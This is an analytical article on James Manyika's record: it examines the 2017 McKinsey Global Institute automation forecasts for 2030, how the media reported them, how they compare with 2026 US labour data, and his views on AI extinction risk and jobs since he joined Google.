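# James Manyika's record on automation and AI risk: the 2017 McKinsey forecasts, Google and the United Nations

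## What the 2017 McKinsey report predicted for 2030 and how it was calculated

James Manyika is a technology executive and former management consultant. As chairman of the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI), the economics research arm of the consultancy McKinsey, he led a 2017 study of how many jobs automation might displace by 2030. He later joined Google as a senior vice president. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from artificial intelligence (AI), organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. From October 2023 to September 2024 he co-chaired the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. The 2017 study is the part of this record that later evidence can test most directly, because it gave numerical estimates for a specific year.

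The McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) dates from 1990. McKinsey's partners fund its research, and no business or government commissions it. Manyika, Jacques Bughin and Jonathan Woetzel, all senior partners, ran the institute in 2017. In January of that year MGI published *A future that works*, on which work activities existing machines could perform. The sequel, *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained*, was dated December 2017 but was in the news from 29 November. Manyika led it together with Susan Lund, Michael Chui, Bughin and Woetzel. *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* compared the work that machines might take over by 2030 with the new work that might appear over the same period, in 46 countries that produce almost 90 percent of world GDP. It modelled six of those countries (China, Germany, India, Japan, Mexico and the United States) in more detail, occupation by occupation.

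### From occupations to automated hours

The tasks within an occupation vary widely in how easily a machine could do them, so MGI rated the tasks. Kane (2017) explained the procedure in *A future that works*, a set of McKinsey slides with the same title as the January report, using retail salespeople as an example. MGI divided about 800 occupations into some 2,000 distinct activities, such as greeting customers. Each activity requires some of 18 human capabilities. Three are social and emotional (sensing, reasoning and output), four are physical (fine motor skill, gross motor skill, navigation and mobility), and the rest cover perception, thinking and language.

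MGI then assessed whether already demonstrated technology had the capabilities each activity requires. The technical automation potential is the share of working hours spent on activities that pass this test, about half worldwide. Fewer than 5 percent of occupations consist entirely of activities that machines could do, but in about 60 percent of occupations, machines could do about a third or more of the activities. By these estimates, most occupations would change and few would disappear, and Manyika and the co-leaders remarked that "Jobs lost, jobs changed, jobs gained" would have worked as a title.

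The technical potential for automation doesn't establish when it will happen, because a machine that can do a task may cost more than the person who does it now, or no one may have built a product for that workplace. To estimate what might happen by 2030, the McKinsey Global Institute also considered the cost of developing and installing systems, the supply and price of labour, benefits other than saved wages (such as quality), and acceptance by regulators and the public. It varied the speed of adoption to produce three scenarios. Machines take over almost none of the world's working hours by 2030 in the slowest scenario, 15 percent in the midpoint scenario, and 30 percent in the fastest.

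Wages matter a great deal in this step because a machine saves an employer more where labour is expensive. This is the main reason the midpoint share ranged from 9 percent of current activities in India to 26 percent in Japan. Industry mix also contributed, as Japan has a lot of manufacturing that includes a lot of routine production. In the forecast, gardeners, plumbers and people who look after children or the elderly were fairly safe because their work is hard to automate and often poorly paid.

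### From hours to jobs

The report's "jobs" are full-time equivalents (FTEs), one FTE being the hours of one full-time worker. To convert automated hours into jobs, MGI assumed that each hour of work a machine takes over removes one hour of employment. Displacement, in the report's sense, is then a single multiplication:

displaced FTEs = share of hours automated × workforce in 2030

MGI projected a 2030 workforce of 2,661 million. Fifteen percent of that is 399 million and 30 percent is 798 million, which MGI rounded to 400 million and 800 million.

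| Scenario | Share of hours automated by 2030 | Work displaced (FTEs) | Workers who must change occupational category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest | almost 0% | about 10 million | under 10 million |
| Midpoint | 15% | 400 million | 75 million |
| Fastest | 30% | 800 million | 375 million |

For the United States, with a projected workforce of 166 million, the shares were 23 percent at the midpoint and 44 percent in the fastest scenario, and the displaced jobs about 39 million and 73 million. (Twenty-three percent of 166 million is nearer 38 million. An unrounded share of 23.5 percent would account for the difference.)

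The technical appendix misprints the formula for these figures as (1 – automation potential) × labour force. At the midpoint, that gives 0.85 × 2,661 million, or about 2,262 million, which is the number of jobs that remain. The appendix's text describes the correct multiplication, and the published totals follow the text, so the misprint did not affect them.

The hour-for-hour assumption matters far more. If software takes over 30 percent of the hours worked by ten sales assistants, the McKinsey Global Institute's method counts three displaced jobs, even if the shop keeps all ten people and gives them other work. The institute acknowledged that employment in a partly automated occupation may hold steady as workers take on new tasks, or may grow if demand for the occupation grows fast enough. The 400 million is therefore a gross count of automated hours, expressed as a number of workers, and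 not a count of dismissals or an estimate of unemployment.

Manyika's team did not keep to this distinction. In a footnote early in the summary, they define "jobs" as full-time equivalents and note that the number of people working is larger because some work part-time. Ten pages later, they describe the same quantity as 400 to 800 million "individuals" who could lose their jobs to automation and need to find new ones.

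### The jobs gained and the changes of occupation

Half of the report was about new work. MGI identified seven sources of demand for labour and estimated them in two scenarios. The trendline scenario extends current patterns of spending and investment. In the step-up scenario, governments, firms and households also choose to build more, spend more on energy, and replace unpaid housework and childcare with paid services.

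| Source of demand, 2016–30 | Trendline (million FTEs) | Added by step-up (million FTEs) |
|---|---|---|
| Rising incomes | 300–365 | – |
| Health care for ageing populations | 50–85 | – |
| Developing and deploying technology | 20–50 | – |
| Infrastructure and buildings | 20–80 | 115–200 |
| Energy transition and efficiency | 0–10 | 0–10 |
| Paid replacement of unpaid domestic work | – | 50–90 |
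| Total | 390–590 | 165–300 |

Together the two columns give 555 to 890 million jobs, well above the 400 million displaced at the midpoint. On the trendline alone the margin is thin, and the low estimate falls just short. The gains are harder to compare with the 800 million jobs displaced at the fastest rate of automation, because the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) calculated them assuming the midpoint rate. Faster automation would presumably eliminate some of the new jobs too. New jobs are also needed for new workers, and MGI expected India's labour force alone to grow by 138 million.

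The report's optimism about US jobs depended on extra investment and on policies that no one had yet adopted. MGI broke down the expected net change in US jobs by the education they require, with losses at every level below a college degree and gains above it. These figures add up to a loss of about 16 million jobs on the trendline and a gain of about 7 million in the step-up scenario.

MGI also allowed for work in occupations that do not exist yet. It used the economist Jeffrey Lin's estimate that 0.56 percent of American jobs each year are in new occupations, and concluded that 8 to 9 percent of the 2030 workforce would be in new kinds of job. Lin's rate does give that share over fourteen to sixteen years, but applying a historical American rate to the whole world is a large extrapolation.

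Displaced workers can find new jobs more easily if their old occupation is still hiring, so MGI separately estimated occupational transitions, meaning moves to a different category of occupation because demand in the old one has fallen. It sorted American occupations into 58 categories and compared the jobs each category would gain on the trendline with the jobs it would lose. It estimated 75 million transitions worldwide at the midpoint (3 percent of the workforce) and 375 million in the fastest scenario (14 percent). For the United States, it estimated 13 to 16 million at the midpoint and 48 to 54 million in the fastest scenario, with the higher figure in each range coming from the trendline. Rich countries had the highest shares of workers affected, with up to a third in the United States and Germany and nearly half in Japan.

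The report also projected how American jobs would be divided among occupations in 2030. Office support (clerks, administrative assistants, payroll staff) would fall from 15 to 12 percent of jobs. Other work in predictable settings, such as assembly lines and kitchens, would fall from 15 to 10 percent, and care providers would rise from 11 to 14 percent. These shares drew little attention in 2017. They are easier to check than the displacement totals because labour statistics count people by occupation but do not measure hours lost to machines.

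The McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) was reassuring about whether there would be enough work, the question that most worried the public. It based its case partly on history. Agriculture fell from 60 percent of American employment in 1850 to under 5 percent by 1970, while total employment grew. MGI estimated that the personal computer had destroyed 3.5 million American jobs and created 19.3 million, most of the new ones in industries that merely use computers. But it also noted that real wages in England stagnated for decades during the Industrial Revolution.

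MGI also ran McKinsey's own macroeconomic model for the six focus countries, using the midpoint rate of automation. In the model, all six were at or very near full employment by 2030, however quickly displaced workers found new jobs. If displaced workers were back in work within a year, wages grew faster than they would have without automation. If some took years, unemployment rose for a time and average wages in 2030 were lower. The full-employment result deserves less weight than the wage result because McKinsey's model is a supply-side general equilibrium model. Models of that type usually return to full employment after a shock because their builders assume that wages and demand adjust.

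Manyika and the co-leaders rejected slowing automation to protect existing jobs, arguing that a slowdown would also reduce the productivity growth that new jobs come from. They wanted governments to embrace the technology and pay for retraining and income support, in many countries on the scale of the Marshall Plan, the American programme that helped rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War.

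### How "400 to 800 million" became the headline

The McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) had three displacement figures for 2030: about 10 million in its slowest scenario, 400 million in its midpoint scenario and 800 million in its fastest. The summary gave the range as 400 to 800 million, which newspapers picked up, and explained that it came from the midpoint and fastest scenarios. The slowest scenario appears in an overview table and a couple of the charts, but MGI chose not to highlight it, calling it an "edge-case scenario" with minimal impact on the workforce. However, a footnote to the table describes the slowest and fastest scenarios together as the two extremes of the range. MGI's headline range therefore left out only the low extreme, so it started at the central estimate.

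Journalists treated 400 million as the forecast's minimum, although its range began near zero. Workplace Insight's *Up to 800 million jobs will be displaced by automation* (2017) put 400 million at "the lower end of the forecast". A Bloomberg story republished by the South African site TechCentral opened with 800 million workers who may lose their jobs, and said 400 million could lose them even if robots spread less quickly. It also reported that there would be other jobs for these workers to move into. The investment news site ImpactAlpha noticed that the range began near zero, but thought it showed variation between countries, when it covered different scenarios for the whole world.

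Some coverage also made the forecast sound more certain than it was. Meyer (2017), in *Robots May Steal As Many As 800 Million Jobs*, wrote for *Fortune* that 400 to 800 million "of today's jobs will be automated by 2030". MGI had written "could", and had calculated its percentages from a projected 2030 workforce. Public Radio of Armenia, relaying the BBC in *Robots to take 800 million jobs by 2030*, reported that up to 800 million workers "will lose their jobs". Gray (2017) kept the "might" in *The robots are coming*, an article for the World Economic Forum, but called the conclusion alarming. Gray and Bloomberg both described 800 million as more than a fifth of the global labour force, whereas MGI's table gives it as 30 percent of the workforce, calculated on a smaller base.

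Near the start of the report's summary, Manyika and his co-leaders wrote, "The intent of this research is not to forecast." They offered the scenarios as a guide for preparation, called them necessarily incomplete, and repeated the disclaimer for the macroeconomic model. Robotics & Automation News nevertheless presented the 800 million figure as a forecast in *Robotics and automation to replace 800 million human workers by 2030*.

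MGI never predicted 800 million redundancies, and the disclaimer is a fair defence against the claim that it did. It is a weaker defence of the 15 percent midpoint, because MGI said it mainly used that figure, built its job-creation estimates around it, and recommended very large public programmes based on the results. A reader could reasonably take 15 percent as MGI's best guess. The full range, from almost nothing to 30 percent, is so wide that hardly any outcome in 2030 could contradict it, so a fair test has to look at the midpoint and the occupation shares.

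### What MGI thought could prove it wrong

The summary explains what might make the results too high or too low, in a box and in the surrounding text and notes. Several of these caveats concern the estimates of new jobs. MGI added up seven sources of demand without modelling how they affect one another, did not claim that the list was complete, and held the pattern of world trade constant. It also did not model changes in relative wages between occupations. This could make the displacement figures too high, since falling pay in a declining occupation reduces the savings from replacing the remaining workers with machines. In the macroeconomic model, MGI assumed that firms would use automation to produce the same value of output with fewer people. It called this conservative because in practice firms may also produce more or better goods.

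The McKinsey Global Institute also cautioned that automation could displace workers faster than earlier technologies had if technical advances kept up their pace and firms adopted them quickly. It thought a larger share of the workforce could be affected if many sectors adopted automation at once.

Faster progress in language has turned out to matter most among the things that could speed up the timetable. MGI counted an activity as automatable only once machines had all the capabilities it requires, so a single missing capability could hold back many activities. In 2017 MGI judged that machines could not yet match people at applying expertise, managing others or dealing with customers and colleagues, and it expected work to shift towards those activities by 2030. Nearly all of them depend on language. If machines learned to handle language sooner than MGI's timetable assumed, automation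 would first reach the professional and office work that the report had treated as relatively sheltered. MGI later revised that timetable.

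## How the 2030 predictions stand in late 2026

Ten of the fourteen years covered by the 2017 report have passed. In its midpoint scenario, the fairest test of its numbers, machines take over 15 percent of the world's working hours by 2030. If automation had advanced at a constant rate, machines would have taken over about 11 percent by now. In the United States, where the midpoint was 39 million displaced jobs by 2030, a constant rate would have displaced about 28 million by now.

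A straight-line projection probably overstates the job displacement to expect by 2026. New technology tends to spread slowly at first and then faster, and the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) assumed something similar. In its 2017 scenarios, machines do half of all current work by about 2053. Going from 15 percent in 2030 to 50 percent in 2053 takes about 1.5 percentage points a year, up from 1.1 points a year before 2030. The comparison is rough, but MGI's midpoint is compatible with somewhat fewer than 28 million displaced US jobs today.

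No official statistic counts displaced hours, so no one can check either figure directly. Labour surveys record no change if software takes over a third of an accountant's tasks and the accountant fills the time with other work. If the accountant's job disappears, the surveys record the loss but not whether a machine, a foreign supplier or a weak economy caused it. The only evidence is therefore indirect, and the best of it comes from the United States.

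### Employment

US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, according to *The Employment Situation* (2026), from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs that month, after growing by an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year. About 0.9 million fewer people were unemployed than in November 2025, but about 0.1 million fewer had jobs too. The participation rate, the share of people aged 16 and over who are working or looking for work, fell from 62.5 to 61.8 percent.

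Economists disagreed about what this means. Rainey (2026) collected their reactions in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, for *The Fiscal Times*. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thought the economy was at or near full employment and short of workers. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called the figures "shockingly weak" and described a labour market with little hiring and few dismissals. Andrew Husby of BNP Paribas thought productivity growth was making up for slow job growth. Husby's account is the closest to what MGI expected automation to do, although he was describing the whole economy and not measuring automation.

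An unemployment rate of 4 percent is consistent with the 2017 report, because MGI's macroeconomic model had the United States at or near full employment in 2030 even with midpoint automation. The rate would also be consistent with machines having displaced hardly anyone, so it doesn't show whether automation is following the midpoint or the slowest scenario. It does count against the mass unemployment that the forecast is popularly read as predicting, at least in the United States so far.

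Wages fit the forecast less well. MGI's model predicted that automation would raise wages as long as displaced workers quickly found new jobs. US hourly earnings rose 3.0 percent in the year to November 2026, but prices rose about 3.7 percent, so real pay fell. This is weak evidence about automation, because one year of high inflation can have many causes.

MGI did worse on the number of US jobs. Its estimates implied a net loss of about 16 million jobs by 2030 on the trendline and a gain of about 7 million in the step-up scenario. Total US employment grew by about 17 million, or 10.9 percent, between 2015 and 2025, to 170.3 million, according to BLS figures in FOX 10 Phoenix's *The 10 fastest-growing jobs in America over the next decade* (2026). For the trendline to come true, the country would have to lose all of those added jobs and roughly 16 million more by 2030. The BLS instead expects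 a gain of another 5.9 million jobs by 2035 (*Employment Projections*, 2026).

### Occupations

MGI expected office support to shrink from 15 to 12 percent of US jobs by 2030, and official statistics can test this prediction better than the others. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 22.0 million office and administrative support jobs in May 2016 and 21.8 million in May 2018, when they made up 15.1 percent of all jobs in its survey. By May 2025 the share was 11.4 percent, according to the bureau's *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026), so on the face of it the prediction has already come true.

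But much of the fall comes from a change in how the government classifies occupations. The old classification placed people who fill shelves and customers' orders in office support (*43-5081 Stock Clerks and Order Fillers*, 2001). The 2018 revision moved them to transportation, as shown in a conversion table in Chmura's *2018 Hybrid SOC Codes in JobsEQ*. The BLS phased in the new system through a hybrid classification in its 2019 and 2020 estimates, and counted 2.2 million stockers and order fillers in May 2020.

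Adding those 2.2 million back gives about 19.9 million office jobs in May 2025, or 12.8 percent of the total. The figure would be a little higher if the number of stockers has grown since 2020. A straight line from 15 percent in 2016 to 12 percent in 2030 passes through 13.1 percent in 2025, so the decline is close to the predicted pace. The number of office jobs has also kept falling under the new classification, from 18.5 million in May 2023 to about 17.7 million in May 2025.

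Automation explains only part of these declines. BLS analysts expect word-processing jobs to shrink partly because other workers will do their own typing, according to TechInformed. They attribute the fall in data-entry jobs to AI and older tools such as optical character recognition, and the fall in switchboard jobs to automated phone systems. Declines caused by older tools still support MGI's 2017 forecast, because it covered every kind of automation.

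The occupational figures also lag behind recent changes. For its May 2025 estimates, published in *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), the BLS combined six rounds of surveys going back to November 2022. The estimates would therefore understate a sudden effect of AI in 2025 and would not show one in 2026. They also exclude the self-employed.

Forecasters expect office work to keep shrinking but disagree about the pace. The BLS projects a loss of 752,100 office jobs, about 4 percent of the total, by 2035, according to Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026). At that pace, the adjusted share would be a little above 12 percent in 2030. In *Generative AI* (2023), a set of McKinsey slides, Singh, Madgavkar and colleagues projected a much steeper fall in demand for office support, of 18 percent between 2022 and 2030, and a 13 percent fall in demand for customer service and sales.

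MGI's prediction for factories and kitchens looks weaker. It expected physical and other work in predictable settings to fall from 15 to 10 percent of jobs. The BLS has no matching category, but production work and food preparation and serving together made up 14.3 percent of jobs in May 2025. That total includes waiters and bartenders, whose work is less predictable than assembly-line work, so it only suggests that the share is falling more slowly than MGI expected. McKinsey seems to have dropped the prediction by 2023. In the slides by Singh and colleagues, no category apart from office support and customer service loses more than 2 percent of its jobs by 2030.

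MGI predicted that care work would rise from 11 to 14 percent of jobs, and it has moved in that direction. Health care employers added an average of 30,000 jobs a month in the year before November 2026, nearly half of all US job growth. Home health and personal care aides, at 4.3 million, are now the largest occupation in the country. The size of the rise is harder to judge. The two BLS health care groups made up 11.4 percent of jobs in May 2025, but MGI's category also included people who look after children, and the 2018 revision moved about 2.5 million personal care aides into one of the BLS groups.

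MGI had also expected work to shift towards managing people and applying expertise. Management jobs rose from 7.1 million in May 2016 to 11.1 million in May 2025, and business and financial jobs from 7.3 million to 10.5 million. (The 2016 figures are from a copy of the BLS table in MyVisaJobs' *May 2016 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*.) Both groups grew while machines were becoming able to do more of their work. The rises are very large, though changes in classification may explain part of them.

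### Technology and MGI's revised estimates

MGI's clearest mistake was about language. In 2017 it judged that machines would not match a typical person's understanding of language before 2027. McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI*, published in June 2023, moved that date to 2023. It also raised the estimated share of working time that could technically be automated from about half to between 60 and 70 percent.

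The increase was greatest in the work that MGI had thought safest from automation. The potential for automating the application of expertise rose by 34 percentage points, and for managing and developing people it rose from 16 to 49 percent. MGI's earlier forecast of what machines would be able to do had been too cautious, and it moved its midpoint estimate of when half of today's work would be automated from about 2053 to 2045, with a range of 2030 to 2060.

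Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues estimated in *Agents, robots, and us*, a November 2025 MGI report, that demonstrated technology could in theory automate about 57 percent of US work hours. They wrote that this was "not a forecast of job losses" and that adoption might take decades. Their estimate is lower than the 2023 figure, but it covers only the United States, so it isn't evidence that MGI had become less optimistic about the technology.

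MGI published its next forecast for American jobs, *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), in September 2026. It estimated that automation could reduce demand for labour by the equivalent of 36 million US jobs over the next decade, while growth elsewhere creates demand for more than 40 million. About 11 million workers might have to change occupation.

| US estimates | 2017 report, midpoint | 2026 report, base estimate |
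|---|---|---|
| Period | 2016–30 | about 2025–35 |
| Jobs' worth of work automated away | 39 million | 36 million |
| Average per year | 2.8 million | 3.6 million |
| Workers who must change occupation | 13–16 million | 11 million |
| Average per year | 0.9–1.1 million | 1.1 million |
| Changes of occupation with the fastest automation | 48–54 million | 16 million |

The two totals for automated work measure different things, because Ramírez and colleagues dropped the hour-for-hour assumption used in 2017. Their figure of 36 million would presumably have been larger under the old method, so MGI now expects automation to move considerably faster than it expected in 2017. An accelerating adoption curve would produce the same pattern, so the new estimate doesn't show whether the old midpoint was right.

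The estimated number of people who must change occupation each year has barely changed, but the worst case has shrunk by more than two thirds, partly because the forecast covers a shorter period. In 2017 MGI counted moves between 58 broad categories, whereas Ramírez and colleagues counted moves between occupations. Those occupations are probably narrower than the 2017 categories, which should have raised the count rather than lowered it. MGI appears much less worried than it was in 2017 that rapid automation would force tens of millions of Americans into new lines of work.

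Ramírez and colleagues expect more than 70 percent of the decline in employment to be in the lowest-paid two fifths of jobs, mainly in offices, shops and transport. They expect growth mainly in health care, construction and management. This is close to the 2017 pattern, even though the 2023 revision found that generative AI affects highly paid knowledge work most. Both findings can be right if professionals remain in demand when machines do part of their work. Ramírez and colleagues give the example of the electronic spreadsheet, which eliminated the jobs of clerks who calculated by hand but not those of accountants.

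They are less reassuring about how easily workers will change occupation. Only about one in seven of those who have to change could do so with little or no retraining, and roughly 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate.

### What studies of AI and employment have found

The strongest evidence of harm concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025), used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to generative AI fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed after late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. Technology companies were cutting back in those years for other reasons, such as higher interest rates, but the gap remained after the economists controlled for shocks to individual firms.

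For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed in 2023 and 2024 a total of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used AI chatbots reported saving about 3 percent of their time on average, but their earnings and recorded hours did not change measurably. The economists could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent.

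Both results could be right, because average pay and hours in an occupation may hardly change if firms hire fewer beginners but keep their existing staff. Ordinary unemployment figures may not show this either. Unemployment among US graduates aged 25 and over was only 2.4 percent in November 2026, but that figure excludes most of the age group in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the damage. Both studies also predate the much more capable AI systems of 2026.

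The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has identified 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs in total, as exposed to AI. Employment in these occupations fell by 0.2 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 percent, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses in Roles Exposed* (2026). Customer service representatives and some kinds of secretaries and salespeople lost the most. If the 18 occupations had grown at the average rate, they would have had about 100,000 more jobs. This shortfall is small compared with MGI's straight-line figure of 28 million, although it counts missing jobs and MGI's figure counts automated hours.

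Highly exposed occupations can still grow. The BLS rates both customer service representatives and web developers as very highly exposed, but it expects customer service to lose 5 percent of its jobs by 2035 and web development to gain nearly 4 percent.

### The scorecard

| Claim in the 2017 report | What is observed | Verdict so far | What would settle it by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines take over 15 percent of the world's working hours, and 23 percent of US hours (midpoint) | No official count of displaced hours | Unknown | Repeated surveys of which tasks people have handed to machines |
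| The United States stays near full employment despite automation | 4.0 percent unemployment, with participation down to 61.8 percent | Right so far | Unemployment in 2030, read together with participation by age |
| US jobs fall by 16 million (trendline) or rise by 7 million (step-up) | A gain of about 17 million from 2015 to 2025 | Trendline wrong so far; step-up right about the direction but too low | Total employment in 2030 |
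| Office support falls from 15 to 12 percent of US jobs | About 12.8 percent in May 2025, with stockers added back | Close to schedule | The 2030 share on the old classification |
| Work in predictable settings falls from 15 to 10 percent | Production and food work together at 14.3 percent | Probably behind schedule | A match of MGI's category to official data, occupation by occupation |
| Care providers rise from 11 to 14 percent | Health care supplies nearly half of recent job growth | Right direction, size unclear | The same occupation-by-occupation match |
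| 13 to 16 million Americans must change occupational category (midpoint) | No count of moves caused by falling demand | Unknown | Surveys that follow the same workers from job to job |
| Machines match typical human understanding of language in 2027 at the earliest | McKinsey moved the date to 2023 | Wrong: it happened sooner | Already settled |

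## The move to Google and the extinction-risk statement

James Manyika had already left McKinsey when it revised its automation estimates in June 2023. After 26 years at the consultancy, he joined Google in January 2022 as its first senior vice president for technology and society, reporting to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Robison (2022), in *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating*, described the role as advancing Google's understanding of how technology affects society, the economy and the environment. Manyika said his job was "not so much to monitor" as to work with Google's teams on building useful technology responsibly.

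The job has grown since then. Google added research to it in April 2023, according to a copy of Wikipedia's *James Manyika* article, and later Google Labs, which develops experimental AI products. In June 2026, Nuwer (2026) gave his title as senior vice president for research, labs, technology and society in *James Manyika*, an interview for *Scientific American*. AI for Good's *Commissioner — James Manyika*, a biography on a United Nations technology site, calls him president for the same areas and also lists learning and sustainability among the teams he leads. He therefore manages people who build AI, as well as speaking for Google about its effects. He also works on some projects at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, which Demis Hassabis runs.

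### What the signatories agreed to

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. It reads "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement lists Manyika among its signatories with his Google title. CAIS checked each signature by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Gerrit De Vynck, in a 2023 profile for *The Washington Post*, and the technology site Futurism also reported that Manyika signed.

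The sentence compares how much priority the risks deserve, not how likely they are, so it commits a signatory to less than some of the coverage suggested. De Vynck, for example, wrote that it put the danger from AI "on par with" that of a nuclear war or a pandemic. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 percent could sign in good conscience, because a 1 percent chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million, far more than Covid-19 killed. A signatory must still accept that the risk is real and that reducing it deserves attention worldwide.

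The statement contains no probability, date or policy proposal. CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for guardrails, new institutions and global action in the organization's press release, but the signatories did not put their names to those proposals.

The CAIS statement was so brief that Manyika could sign it without changing his position on a proposed pause in AI development. Thousands of people had signed an open letter calling for the pause in the spring of 2023. Two weeks before the CAIS statement appeared, Manyika discussed the letter in Marketplace's *A search for the right balance in building out AI* (2023). "I share many of those concerns," he said, but he was not convinced that a pause was the way to address them.

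### Whether signing was a change of mind

Signing the statement would be a change of mind only if Manyika had previously dismissed the risk of extinction. The 2017 McKinsey report can't show that he had, because it was about jobs. *The Coming AI Spring*, a 2019 essay by Manyika and Jacques Bughin, doesn't obviously contradict his signing either. On its page for Manyika's commentaries, Project Syndicate summarises the essay as covering AI's huge potential benefits and inevitable challenges, which would fit either dismissing the risk or taking it seriously.

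An interview from September 2021, when Manyika still chaired MGI, is much better evidence. Lucas Perry conducted it for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, which published it as *James Manyika on Global Economic and Technological Trends*. Manyika called existential risks from AI "non-zero probability concerns" that deserved every effort. He also said he was "not super worried about those any time soon".

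Manyika thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across all kinds of problems, was still far off because researchers had not worked out how to make AI reason about causes, think deliberately step by step, or transfer learning from one task to another. He declined to give a date because a breakthrough could come at any time. He recalled that the experts in Martin Ford's 2018 book of interviews, *Architects of Intelligence*, in which he also appeared, had given estimates ranging from 2029 to about 500 years away.

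But if AGI did arrive, Manyika thought people might not be able to fix its problems by trial and error, as they usually do with technology. He said "we may not have the opportunity to iterate", because the step might be impossible to undo. He also pointed out that misuse of AI is harder to detect and trace than the use of nuclear or chemical weapons. Both are standard arguments for taking extinction risk seriously, and he was making them more than a year and a half before he signed the statement.

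*Getting AI Right* (Manyika, 2022) introduced an issue of the journal *Dædalus* on AI and society, published in spring 2022, shortly after he joined Google. In it, he reported growing agreement among leading researchers that they should prepare for powerful AGI, including how to keep it safe and under control. He also noted that some researchers thought such concerns were overblown. Others thought the danger was distant but wanted research to start immediately, a position close to his own in 2021.

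In the essay, Manyika also asked whether AI is worth pursuing at all, and answered with "a conditional yes". To set out the conditions, he asked readers to imagine that it is 2050 and AI has turned out to be hugely beneficial, and to say what happened. Making powerful AI safe was among the first conditions on his list, along with spreading the benefits widely, governing AI responsibly and adapting society's institutions. He thought too much money and talent was going into commercial uses and too little into these problems. He later cut his list of problems from ten to five for another essay (Wladawsky-Berger, 2024). Manyika also co-chairs the AI2050 programme, according to Schmidt Sciences' *James Manyika*.

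At a *Fortune* conference in December 2022, Manyika spoke of an "extraordinary range of risks and challenges". Robison reported his examples as effects on jobs, systems that don't work as expected and deliberate misuse. Extinction was not among them, but a few conference remarks are weak evidence of what he thought was impossible.

Manyika had therefore accepted the risk before he signed, so signing was not a reversal, but his sense of its urgency may have changed. When Perry asked him in 2021 what the world's most important problems were, he named climate change, inequality and uneven economic development, and later added relations between the United States and China and the role of technology. His concerns about technology included privacy and disinformation, and he discussed catastrophic AI only after Perry raised it. Less than two years later, he signed the statement calling for extinction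 risk from AI to be a global priority.

Progress in AI could explain the difference. Language models improved rapidly between 2021 and May 2023, and sooner than McKinsey had expected. An expert who thought the danger was distant in 2021 had good reason to think it was closer by the end of that period. But the statement gives no date for the danger, so Manyika's timetable may not have changed.

### What he has said about AI risk since signing

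After signing the statement, Manyika again spoke publicly about both the benefits and the dangers of AI. He told De Vynck that AI was "an amazing, powerful, transformational technology", and conceded that "bad things could happen". Futurism called the second remark meaningless because it is compatible with almost any outcome. That criticism of the remark is fair, although he had been much more specific in the 2021 interview. In a 2024 article for Fortune, he described the coming year as "a moment of urgent opportunity", if the world got AI right.

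Manyika has been more direct when asked about particular critics. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and another signatory, has long warned that people could lose control of advanced AI. In NDTV's *Need To Be Bold And Responsible*, Manyika called Russell's concerns "very important" and said that AI was too important to leave unregulated or to regulate badly.

Manyika's clearest statement on existential risk since 2023 comes from a Bloomberg interview in the autumn of 2026. Kanchwala (2026) reported it for India's *Free Press Journal* in *We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate*. Manyika said that "the dangers have always been real" and that any risk of an existential crisis had to be taken seriously. He added that "capability development should not outrun our ability to manage risks and complexities." In 2021 he had said he was not very worried for the time being,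 but the remarks Kanchwala quoted contain no such reassurance.

### What he has said about jobs

Manyika's view of jobs has changed less. In 2021 he told Perry that he worried about pay and about whether people could retrain fast enough, but not about work disappearing over the next couple of decades. A machine that reads scans can make a radiologist more productive and better paid, because the radiologist still does other skilled work. But if a machine takes over the most skilled part of a job, many more people can do what remains, and wages may fall.

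He made much the same case in May 2026 to the journalist Casey Newton, in Platformer's *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI*. Some jobs would decline, some would grow and many more would change, as MGI had written in 2017. He said machines could do far more tasks than in 2017, but could still do about 90 percent of the tasks in under 10 percent of occupations. Many tasks also depend on one another. If a machine does one task in seconds but a person must do the next, the person's speed limits the whole job.

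Newton asked how Manyika could separate his views as a student of labour markets from his views as a Google executive. Manyika replied that the real conflict was between the AI researcher in him, who expects rapid change, and the labour economist, who expects the economy to absorb it slowly. He still has a conflict of interest, since Google benefits if people are less afraid of its products. But he held the same view of jobs at McKinsey, so the view did not come from working at Google.

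His most quoted argument is weaker. "Well, two years is up," he told Newton of predictions that half of all jobs would be gone within two years, and he offered to bet against anyone who repeated them. Employment figures refute any such prediction, but Manyika did not say who had made it. Newton had asked him about Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Suleyman had said that all white-collar work would be automatable within 18 months, which is a claim about technology, not dismissals. Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, rather than half of all jobs, within five years, according to a Future of Life Institute survey of company leaders' statements. That deadline is 2030, so it is too early to say that Amodei was wrong.

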